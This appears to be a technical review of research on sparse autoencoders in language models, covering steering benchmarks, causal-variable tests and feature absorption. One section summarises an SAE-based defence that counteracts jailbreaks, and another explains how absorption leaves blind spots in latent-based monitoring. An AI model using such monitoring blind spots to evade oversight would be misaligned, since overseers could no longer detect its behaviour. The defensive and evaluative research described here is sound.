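Arad and colleagues then steered Gemma 2 9B with the AxBench latents and dropped those with low output scores. The figures in the first and last two rows of the table come from Wu and colleagues.

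| Steering score, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But much of the increase appeared when they reran the test without filtering. The rerun accounts for about three-quarters of the increase from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31, and a little under a third of the increase at layer 20. Compared with the unfiltered scores from the rerun, filtering improved steering by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

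Arad and colleagues changed the test in several ways that could have raised the unfiltered scores. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. They matched the instructions to the type of concept, so a coding concept came with coding instructions, whereas AxBench took all its steering instructions from one general set. They also averaged each rating over five answers before taking the harmonic mean, while AxBench calculates the harmonic mean for each answer. Averaging first can only raise a score or leave it the same. For example, suppose one fluent answer mentions the concept but doesn't follow the instruction, and another follows the instruction but doesn't mention the concept. Scored separately, both get 0. If the ratings are averaged first, they become 1, 1 and 2, and the score is 1.2.

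ReFT-r1 and the other baselines might have improved with the same changes, but Arad and colleagues copied the baseline scores from AxBench instead of rerunning the methods.

Each latent in the test has its own concept, so the filter also removes concepts. The score of 0.546 is an average over only the concepts whose latents passed, while the baselines' scores are averages over all 500. In a separate sample of latents from every layer, even the lenient threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. The remaining concepts are probably easier for every method, since their latents are the ones tied to particular words.

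Someone who wants to steer a model towards a given concept can't switch to an easier one. The output score would be more useful to them for choosing among several latents that seem to match the concept. They can also use it to spot a latent that is unlikely to work, and could then try a different method.

### Labelling latents with forum tags

Jørgensen and Hansen blame the text labels more than the latents. They replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags that users had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, covering subjects such as cooking, law and sports. They used Gemma 2 9B again, but at layers 17 and 32.

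For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a latent fires and treated the latent as predicting a tag when that share passed a threshold. They then scored every pairing of a latent with a tag, using a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct predictions, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The factor c depends on the tag's frequency, and with their settings it is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1% of posts. The rule therefore strongly favours latents that rarely fire on anything except the tagged subject. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs from each forum.

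On several forums, the average steering score was close to the score AxBench reported for LoRA. With the alcohol latent turned up, one successful answer, which scored 1.5, correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the reader to drink responsibly.

As in the study of output scores, LoRA's figure comes from AxBench's own concepts and layers, so LoRA and the SAEs were tested on different tasks. Prompting was the only rival method that Jørgensen and Hansen ran on their own tags, and it still had the higher overall score, although they claim in their title that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". Prompting also did clearly better on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, and they suggest that this is because the model understands simple labels more easily. LoRA would probably have improved on the tags too.

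The result does show that the latents' labels were partly responsible for their low scores in AxBench. On the concept rating alone, which ignores fluency and the instruction, steering with the pipeline's latents nearly matched prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia labels, they got low scores much like AxBench's. The pipeline's latents steered better than random ones even under their original Neuronpedia labels, so the pipeline finds better latents as well as better names. Removing the output score from the pipeline made only a modest difference. Latents that people's tags identify cleanly thus seem to steer the model toward the same subject fairly often, even though detecting a subject and steering toward it are different.

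The method needs a lot of labelled data. It also starts with the latents and finds the tags they match best, while most users want to start with a concept and find a latent for it. As a result, a user gets the 50 concepts that the SAE happens to represent well. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the pipeline on steering results from layer 32 and seven of the forums, but they held out layer 17 and the other four forums. When they tried the pipeline on Llama 3.1 8B, they could not steer the model well.

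They recommend the method for research but consider it less useful in production, because they see steering as "controlled damage" to the model. They also found that the judge made errors. In one answer, steering with a latent for Spain made the model write its code comments in Spanish, but the judge gave that answer 0 for the concept.

### Did AxBench handicap SAEs with a single strength?

Jørgensen and Hansen also attribute AxBench's low SAE scores to its steering strengths. They say Wu and colleagues used one strength for every latent, whereas they themselves chose one for each pair of latent and tag. But Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength for each method "independently for every concept" and multiplying it by the latent's largest known activation. Arad and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept. Separate strengths therefore can't explain why the later scores are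 higher, although Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 instructions to set theirs, which makes the choice less noisy than with five.

A single strength for all latents would have been unfair. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the steering strength each latent needed to raise a model's refusal rate on a set of prompts by 10 percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the required strength ranged from 2 to 10, and 12 of the 100 latents never produced that increase. Latents whose directions lay close to those of many other latents tended to need less, perhaps because pushing one also pushes its neighbours. In the clearest case, the rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was −0.546. Crowding can help a researcher decide which latents to try first, but it doesn't predict the strength each one needs.

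The later study, by Jørgensen and Hansen, also gets no advantage from how it applied the steering strength. It fixed each latent at a chosen value, a method that scored an average of 0.088 in AxBench, against 0.165 for adding the latent's direction.

The table compares the three studies.

| | Concepts scored | Labels used to choose latents | Rival methods run on the same concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
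| Wu and colleagues | 500 per layer, from latents' text labels | None, or 144 examples per concept | Prompting, fine-tuning and supervised directions |
| Arad and colleagues | Those whose latents pass the filter | None | None |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | The 50 best matches per forum | Tagged posts from 11 forums | Prompting |

Only AxBench compares SAE latents with supervised directions on the same concepts. The difference in means scored 0.074 higher than the latents on average, but only 0.018 higher at layer 31 of the larger model. The replies give good reason to think that better-chosen latents would do better than AxBench reported, but they don't show that those latents would beat a supervised direction for a concept chosen in advance.

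### Later work on choosing latents

Choosing a whole SAE by its interpretability is difficult too, much like choosing latents by their descriptions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and gave each one an automatic interpretability score and an AxBench steering score. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.298, so in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among the densest.

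Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Unlike the output score, this measure doesn't depend on a list of words that the latent is supposed to promote. The latents they selected steered 53% better on average than those selected by output score. Among these latents, interpretability no longer predicted how well they steered. Each latent was still tested on its own concept, so some of the 53% gain may again come from easier concepts.

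Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the task and using many latents at once. The usual procedure ranks latents by how differently they behave on positive and negative examples and keeps the top hundred or so. They found that replacing half of these with latents picked at random from slightly lower in the ranking sometimes improved steering. One likely reason is that SAEs tend to split a concept into several similar latents, some of which fire too rarely or weakly to rank highly. Adding the close neighbours of the top latents usually gave a small improvement.

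Their experiment also compares SAE methods with supervised directions on the same steering targets, which the replies to AxBench don't do. The best of the four SAE methods beat both the probe and the difference in means in five of the six combinations of model and task, sometimes by a wide margin. All four used the same labelled examples as the supervised directions, so the SAE didn't save any labelling. With four SAE methods and only two supervised ones, SAEs also had more chances to produce the best result.

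### Steering as a defence against jailbreaks

The strongest case for SAE steering in safety is *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, by Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues at Apple and ETH Zurich (2026). They change the model's activations instead of detecting and blocking jailbreaks, so that the model responds to a disguised harmful request more as it would to the same request stated plainly.

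Their method pairs each harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak. Comparing the latents on the words both prompts share shows how the jailbreak changes the model's representation of the request. A statistical test picks out the latents that shift consistently, and the defence pushes those latents back by their average shift.

On four models, this method balanced safety and usefulness better than steering with the difference in means. The advantage held for kinds of jailbreak absent from the training pairs, and for an attack that adapts its prompts to the model's responses. In detection, by contrast, SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The main drawback was that the models followed instructions less well as safety improved. A fine-tuning method achieved greater safety on three of the four models, but its balance between safety and usefulness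 can't be adjusted afterwards.

Assogba and colleagues typically needed tens to hundreds of latents for a robust effect. They think earlier tests such as AxBench found SAE steering ineffective because those tests used very few latents and relied on the text labels. Their own method uses about 2,000 pairs of prompts instead of the labels, so it is at least as supervised as the difference in means.

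The SAE isn't even needed once the defence is running. If the method changes latent i by Δᵢ, multiplies all the changes by a strength α, and adds back the reconstruction error, the new activation is

x′ = x + α Σ Δᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i and the sum covers the chosen latents. The sum is the same for every token, so the whole defence amounts to adding one fixed vector, just as with the difference in means. The SAE's contribution is to split the average shift into parts, so that the statistical test can discard the parts that are inconsistent or irrelevant. When Assogba and colleagues left out both the matching of words and the statistical test, the model became safe but nearly useless.

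Yoo and Skapars got a similar benefit in detecting deception by filtering principal components, which don't require an SAE. Running the same filter on principal components of the jailbreak shifts would show whether the defence depends on the SAE's directions or only on having some way to divide up the shift. Some of the SAE method's better balance may also come from having more combinations of settings to choose from, since it can adjust both the strength and the number of latents, while the difference in means can adjust only the strength.

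## Locating the variables a model computes with

Steering can push a model towards a subject along a direction that the model never normally uses. To explain an answer, a researcher needs to know which part of an activation the model used to produce it. The usual test is to swap that part between runs on two inputs. If the output changes as predicted, the part matters to the behaviour, or "causally mediates" it.

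In the main benchmark for locating the variables a model computes with, a supervised method called distributed alignment search (DAS) did best. SAE latents did no better than neurons, the individual entries of the activation, although they had seemed well suited to the task.

### One swap, worked through

Suppose a researcher thinks they have found where a model stores a city's country. They run the model on a prompt about Toronto (the base input) and one about Tokyo (the source input). Then they rerun the Toronto prompt, but at one layer they overwrite the part of the activation they think holds the country with its value from the Tokyo run. This is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. If the researcher is right, the model should now complete "Toronto is a city in the country of" with "Japan". It should still answer "North America" when asked for the continent.

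The second requirement is essential. Copying the whole activation would also produce "Japan", but only by turning Toronto into Tokyo.

For a toy version, take activations with two entries. The model stores the country along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), with 5 for Canada and 10 for Japan. It stores the continent along v = (0.8, −0.6), with 0 for North America and 5 for Asia. Toronto's activation is then 5u + 0v = (3, 4), and Tokyo's is 10u + 5v = (10, 5). If b is the base activation and s the source activation, a swap along a direction d of length one gives

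x′ = b + [(s − b)·d] d

Here s − b is (7, 1), and its dot product with u is 5, so a swap along u gives (3, 4) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8).

| What the swap copies | New activation | Country | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 4) | 5 (Canada) | 0 (North America) |
| Everything | (10, 5) | 10 (Japan) | 5 (Asia) |
| The first neuron | (10, 4) | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| The second neuron | (3, 5) | 5.8 | −0.6 |
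| The direction u | (6, 8) | 10 (Japan) | 0 (North America) |

Swapping the first neuron alone moves both the country and the continent most of the way to Tokyo's, and swapping the second alone changes little. Only the swap along u changes the country without changing the continent. A real model has to distinguish many countries, so it may represent the country along several directions.

### Information that the model holds but does not use

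A probe could find a direction that predicts the country perfectly and still fail this test, because the later layers may not use that direction to compute the answer. If the answer depends only on the product r·x, changing x along any direction perpendicular to r has no effect on it. But x may still vary with the country along such a direction, perhaps as a by-product of an earlier computation or because the model uses the country for another task. A probe can read the country there because its training doesn't depend on how the model uses the activations.

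In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) cite an example from Konrad and colleagues in which a linear classifier can detect from a pretrained model's activations how a text frames a moral question. However, the direction that represents the framing is nearly perpendicular to the one that determines the model's moral judgements, and it has no measurable effect on them.

### Distributed alignment search

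DAS, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for directions that pass the swap test. It works as follows:

1. The researcher names a variable that the model might compute, such as the city's country, and chooses a layer, a token and a number of directions k.
2. They collect pairs of prompts and work out what the model should answer for each pair if only that variable were swapped.
3. The search starts from k random directions, all perpendicular to one another.
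4. For each pair, it swaps the activation along those directions and lets the model finish its answer.
5. It measures the cross-entropy loss between the model's answer and the expected one, and adjusts the directions to reduce that loss. The model's own weights stay fixed.
6. The researcher tests the final directions on pairs held out from training.

If the directions are the columns of a matrix P, the swap in step 4 is

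x′ = b + PPᵀ(s − b)

The word "distributed" refers to the fact that each direction can involve every neuron.

DAS is supervised, since it needs an expected answer for every training pair, but it is not a probe. A probe learns to score an input from labels that describe that input. In DAS, the labels specify what the model should output after a swap, and training evaluates a direction only by its effect on that output. DAS is more demanding because the researcher needs paired prompts and a hypothesis about how the model reaches its answer, and must run the model at every training step.

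### The first tests, on GPT-2

In May 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used supervised features as the standard for judging SAEs. Their task was indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had traced how GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, does this. Three attributes describe each prompt: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first. Makelov and colleagues used labels for these attributes to build a dictionary of features, and then compared it with SAEs on three tests:

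- whether the model can still do the task when the dictionary's reconstructions replace its activations
- whether changing a few features can change one attribute, such as the repeated name
- whether the features have clear meanings that match their effects

The second test ignored what the latents meant and allowed a different choice of latents for every prompt, so an SAE with unfamiliar but useful concepts could still do well. The SAEs found interpretable latents for the task, but the SAEs gave less control over the model than the supervised features did. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts needed fewer changes than SAEs trained on general web text, but neither matched the supervised features.

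When two attributes both mattered, the SAEs trained on the task tended to learn only the one with the larger activations, even if the difference was slight. They also split binary attributes into many latents with no clear meaning.

The city example comes from RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues (2024) that tests whether a method can change one fact about an entity without changing others. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) applied its design to four public SAEs in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. GPT-2 small is weak at geography, so they put five worked examples in each prompt and kept 40 cities whose country and continent it identified correctly. These gave 1,600 swaps for each fact.

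Neurons and latents need a further step, because someone has to decide which of them to swap. Chaudhary and Geiger learned this choice from the same kind of training pairs that DAS uses. Each neuron or latent gets a gate g between 0 and 1, and its value after the swap is

(1 − g) × base value + g × source value

Training adjusts the gates to produce the expected answers and gradually forces each one to 0 or 1. The choice of latents therefore depends on labelled data, as in an SAE probe.

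The table shows the results for swapping the country at layer 1. The last column gives the share of the model's knowledge of the cities that remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation, before any swap.

| Features | Country changed correctly | Continent kept | Average | Knowledge after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% | 100% |
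| OpenAI SAE | 95% | 51% | 73% | 95% |
| Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 43% | 56% |
| Apollo SAE, first version | 84% | 24% | 54% | 67% |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 86% | 33% | 59% | 1% |

Interventions on the neurons and on the features of the OpenAI SAE, a TopK design, changed the country as reliably as DAS but often changed the continent too. The gates selected 89% of the neurons, so intervening on them was close to copying the whole activation. The other three SAEs lost much of the model's knowledge in reconstruction, which probably explains part of their low scores. At layer 5, the OpenAI SAE scored 70%, slightly below the neurons' 73%.

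DAS found directions that separate the two facts almost perfectly, so an SAE whose latents covered those directions could have matched it. But this was a small test with an old model and early SAEs, and the held-out swaps involved the same 40 cities.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, extended the comparison to newer models and other kinds of variable. One part of their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark concerns circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. The other part, on causal variables, covers five sets of problems:

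- **Cities.** The variables are a city's country, continent and language, as in RAVEL.
- **Multiple-choice questions about colours.** One variable is the position of the right answer in the list, and the other is its letter.
- **Multiple-choice science questions.** The variables are the same two.
- **Addition of two-digit numbers.** The variable is the carried 1.
- **Indirect objects.** The variables are the position and the identity of the repeated name.

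For each problem, Mueller and colleagues wrote a small causal model, which is a simple procedure that uses the variable to reach the answer. Suppose the base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47. The first sum carries a 1 and the second doesn't. Swapping only the carried digit should therefore turn the answer to 17 + 25 from 42 into 32. Faithfulness is the share of N test pairs on which the language model does what the procedure predicts:

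faithfulness = (1/N) Σ [language model's answer after the swap = procedure's answer after the swap]

The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The indirect-object problems use a squared error instead. Mueller and colleagues kept only pairs that the language model answers correctly without a swap.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, though not every model on every problem. The SAEs were Gemma Scope and its Llama counterpart. Neurons, principal components and SAE latents all had learned gates. The table gives faithfulness in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Every row except the last is for Gemma.

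| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Language | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Answer position, colours | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer letter, colours | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
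| Answer position, science | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Carried digit | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carried digit, Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

SAE latents were tested on 16 combinations of model and variable. Averaged across layers, DAS scored highest in 15 of them, and the latents scored 1 to 14 points below the neurons in all 16. At the best layer, the latents beat the neurons in three combinations, each by one point. Mueller and colleagues write on the project's website that the SAE results vary a lot, sometimes approaching the best methods and sometimes the worst.

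A method that swapped nothing would score about 50 on the city tests, because half of them require the answer to change and half require it to stay the same. The city results are therefore weaker than the raw scores suggest. Even DAS scores only modestly above that baseline for the country in Gemma.

No method did better than chance at finding the carried digit in Gemma, and the methods found only faint signs of it in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have such a variable, or may store it in a form that no set of directions can capture. A low score can therefore mean that the method failed or that the hypothesis was wrong. Comparing methods is still informative when one of them succeeds, because its success shows that the model has a variable to find.

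DAS has an obvious advantage because it is trained directly to succeed on this kind of test. Mueller and colleagues found its lead unsurprising and treat it as a target for unsupervised methods. The comparison between latents and neurons is fairer, because both use gates trained in the same way. It may still put latents at some disadvantage, since there are many more of them to choose from and the colour questions offer only about 100 training examples. The gap was 6 to 14 points on the multiple-choice problems but only 1 to 4 on the cities, which have far more training data. The latents were never clearly ahead, even with ample data.

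### Directions the model does not normally use

A successful swap shows that a direction can change the answer, but not that the model ordinarily uses that direction. DAS searches through many directions for one that works, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a search can find one the model doesn't ordinarily use.

Take a network that turns a number n into the activation (n, 0, n) and then computes its output as

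output = 0 × first entry + 2 × second entry + 1 × third entry

The output is always n, and it comes entirely from the third entry. The first entry varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Changing the second entry would have a strong effect, but it is always zero.

We can now swap from n = 5 into n = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third entry. The activations differ by (4, 0, 4), so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the predicted answer, but the swap produced it through the second entry, which the network never normally uses. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They found cases in GPT-2's handling of indirect objects and recall of facts, and argued that such cases should be common inside the MLP layers, which do one of the two kinds of computation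 in a language model.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped develop DAS, defended the method in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that the test for an illusion also classifies the third entry as one, although Makelov and colleagues regard that entry as the correct answer in the toy network. They also questioned the evidence from the indirect-object task. The disputed swaps in MLP layers gave the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these prompts right. Wu and colleagues concluded that the search had found nothing, and that ordinary DAS practice would have rejected the result.

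The two groups disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find a direction that they accept as genuine, and they thought swaps in the residual stream, where most of the benchmark's swaps take place, were less prone to the problem.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the risk by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The planted units stay inactive on every ordinary test prompt but can change the answer when a swap pushes the activations outside their usual range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) had already found that swaps often push them that far. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that". When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successes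 on this task relied mainly on the planted units, so DAS evidently uses such pathways when they exist.

Unmodified models showed much less of this. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen 2.5 7B, however, about 30% of successful swaps on a grammar task relied on such units, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to be genuine. Their detector is unreliable when each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures don't entirely rule out hidden pathways.

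Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with copying the whole activation at the same place. At 16,489 of 18,221 places in six small models, a single DAS direction moved the output significantly further, even though the whole activation includes the part that DAS swaps. In one example, about a film review, copying the whole activation at a verb produced 9% of the change that replacing the entire input would produce, while the DAS direction produced 86%.

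To a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. If one direction moves the answer by 3 and everything else moves it back by 2, the whole activation moves it by 1. The usual loss in DAS is lower when the effect is larger, so training tends to find directions whose effect the rest of the activation normally cancels. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, training for a match to the whole activation's effect, most of the excess effect disappeared. They recommend reporting the whole activation's effect beside every DAS result.

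Tanyel and Ayvaz also show that directions found without running any swaps can have a real effect. An error in the released code had affected the published scores on 19 of the 29 tasks in CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks. After correcting it, they found that probes and the difference in means had nearly as much effect as copying the whole activation, and only DAS consistently had more.

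They did not rerun the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, so it is unknown how much of DAS's lead there comes from the loss. The city problems partly guard against this, because the answer must stay the same in half of the tests, and a direction that pushes hard on every answer would fail those. A hidden pathway specific to countries could still pass. None of this improves how SAEs compare with neurons, since the gates for both are also trained to produce the expected answers.

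### Newer entries

In late 2025, two extensions of DAS that add nonlinear functions to the training beat the original on the benchmark. One team submitted both to the shared task described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). On Llama 3.1, the simpler extension raised the layer average from 75 to 84 for the continent, from 58 to 70 for the country and from 63 to 72 for the language. It made almost no difference for the carried digit (53 against 54).

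A more flexible method needs a stricter check. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, one can match any neural network to any procedure if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. A perfect score would then give no information about the network. The extensions use much less complicated mappings, but Arad and colleagues warn that such a method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model.

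An unsupervised method, the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), has since done much better than SAEs. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses this older statistical technique to divide the space of activations into many regions. MFA describes each activation by the centre of its region and its position along a few directions that matter locally. As with SAE latents, learned gates determine which pieces to swap.

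At the best layer, MFA beat SAE latents on all eight combinations of model and variable, and it beat neurons on five of the six that involve cities. For the continent in Gemma, MFA scored 85.7, compared with 84.2 for DAS, 71.7 for SAE latents and 69.7 for neurons. MFA also narrowly beat DAS on the continent in Llama. DAS did better than MFA on the country and the language, and much better on the position of the right answer (92.0 against 80.2 in Gemma, and 91.7 against 70.5 in Llama).

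The comparison somewhat favours MFA, because Shafran and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's own training data, while the SAEs were trained on general text. They also scored MFA on the validation examples and copied the other methods' scores from the original paper. Still, the result suggests that SAEs did badly partly because they describe all activations with one global set of directions, and not only because they are trained without labels. Using only the centres of MFA's regions worked just as well for facts about cities in Gemma, but cut the score for answer position from 80 to 39. The model seems to represent a city's continent largely by which region the activation is in, and the position of an answer by smaller variations within a region.

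### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

All these tests start with a named variable and labelled pairs. SAEs have had more success when researchers have no labels for what they want to change. Marks had argued that a fair test of interpretability would let a person decide which latents a probe may use, and ran such a test with Rager and colleagues in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025).

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learned to rely heavily on gender. The researchers estimated how much each SAE latent contributed to the classifier's decisions and selected the ones with the largest effects. A person then read text that activated these latents, judged which ones concerned gender, and switched those off. The classifier became much better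 at recognising the professions of male nurses and female professors. After retraining with those latents still off, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data.

Removing latents did not require biographies in which gender did not predict profession, which a gender probe or DAS would have needed to separate the two. It worked better here than it had for Kantamneni and colleagues because the language model's activations still contained plenty of information about profession after the gender latents were turned off. The method depends on the unwanted cue having its own latents and on a person recognising them.

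## Artificial data with known features: why the gap exists

When an SAE does badly on a real model, the cause may be either the SAE or the concept being tested, and it is hard to tell which without knowing the model's true features. With artificial data, researchers choose the features themselves, so they can check every latent against them.

### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates each activation by choosing which features are active, giving each one a strength, and adding up the corresponding directions. The linear representation hypothesis is therefore true of this data by design. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average activation contains 34 features.

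Other properties imitate what researchers expect of real models. The most common features are active on up to 40% of activations and the rarest on about one in 2,000. Some features tend to occur together. About two-thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Two features with the same parent never occur together. The features' directions overlap about as much as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would expect if Gemma 2 2B stored a billion features.

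They trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each. This is deliberately fewer than the data has features, because they assume real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has features. For each latent, they found the true feature whose direction it matched best and used F1 to measure how well the latent detected that feature. F1 is high only when both precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches) are high.

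The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached a mean F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained on the same activations reached 0.974. Raising an SAE's L0 improved its recall but lowered its precision, and no setting came close to the probes.

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from more than a million labelled activations and each had a threshold tuned to maximise its F1. An SAE latent counted as firing at any strength above zero, so tuned thresholds might have raised the SAE scores somewhat.

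In another way, the scoring flatters the SAEs. With 4,096 latents, at least three-quarters of the features can't have a latent of their own, and these missing features don't lower the score. Someone who picked a feature at random would usually find no latent for it, but could still train a probe. (The published probe scores cover only the 4,096 most common features, so probes for rarer ones may do worse.)

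Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis. Their result shows that faults in SAEs are enough to produce a gap, but not that these faults explain the whole gap in real models, where some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. They also acknowledge that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate.

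### Feature absorption

Some of the faults are easiest to see with two features. Suppose a model has a direction s for words that start with S and a perpendicular direction h for the word "short", both of length one. The activation is s on other S words and s + h on "short". An SAE with two latents can rebuild s + h perfectly in two ways.

| | Directions of the two latents | Strengths on "short" | Total strength |
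|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | s and h | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | s and (s + h)/√2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second solution uses one latent instead of two and has a lower L1 penalty, so training favors it. The "starts with S" latent then must not activate on "short". Its encoder can do this by computing ReLU(x·s − x·h), which is 1 on an ordinary S word and 0 on "short". A linear probe with weights s gives 1 on both.

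Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to spell. They trained a probe for each letter on the activation at the new word, then looked for the latent whose encoder was most similar to that probe. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probes' F1.

In one SAE, the "starts with S" latent had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A second latent, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction overlapped with the S probe about a fifth as much as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

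Switching off the second latent, the one for "short", hurt the model's spelling of that word far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the part of this latent along the probe's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the latent was carrying the information about the first letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where none of the main latents activate and a single other latent has a dominant effect.

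Absorption is a particular problem for monitoring. A latent can have an accurate description and fire on nearly every example someone checks, but miss one common form of the behaviour because that form has its own latent. An SAE probe can compensate by including the second latent, but each added latent may fix only one word or special case. This could be one reason scores on the 113 datasets kept rising as the probes used more latents.

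### Feature splitting

An SAE can also divide a concept among several latents without leaving gaps. In another Gemma Scope SAE, one latent fires on words that start with a lower-case "l" and another on words that start with a capital "L". Neither latent alone detects the letter well, but a probe that uses both does much better. In cases like this, Chanin and colleagues found that adding the second latent typically raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

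Splitting therefore does little harm to an SAE probe, which can combine the parts, but more to a user who searches the text labels and takes the first match. Researchers still use the first-letter task to measure both problems, for example in *Tree SAE* (2026), which describes a hierarchical design.

Unlike absorption, splitting is not clearly a mistake. Whether uppercase and lowercase letters should share a latent depends on what the user wants to detect, and the SAE is trained without that information.

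### Hedging and missing features

Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, but an SAE with too few latents has a different problem. A latent for one feature picks up part of a related feature that has no latent of its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*.

In a simple example, an SAE has a single latent and the data has two perpendicular features, a parent and a child that appears only with the parent. Of ten tokens, three contain the parent alone, one contains both, and six contain neither. The parent's direction is (1, 0) and the child's is (0, 1), so the nonzero activations are (1, 0) three times and (1, 1) once.

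If the latent points exactly along the parent, it reconstructs the first three perfectly but misses the child on the fourth, for a total squared error of 1. If it tilts to about (0.96, 0.29), the squared error is 0.08 on each of the first three and 0.45 on the fourth, for a total of about 0.70. Training selects the tilted latent because its total error is lower, even though it represents the parent less purely.

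Even without a hierarchy, if the two features tend to occur together, the latent for one can absorb some of the other and may then fire when only the other is present. If they tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. Increasing the sparsity penalty sometimes helps in the first case but not in the second.

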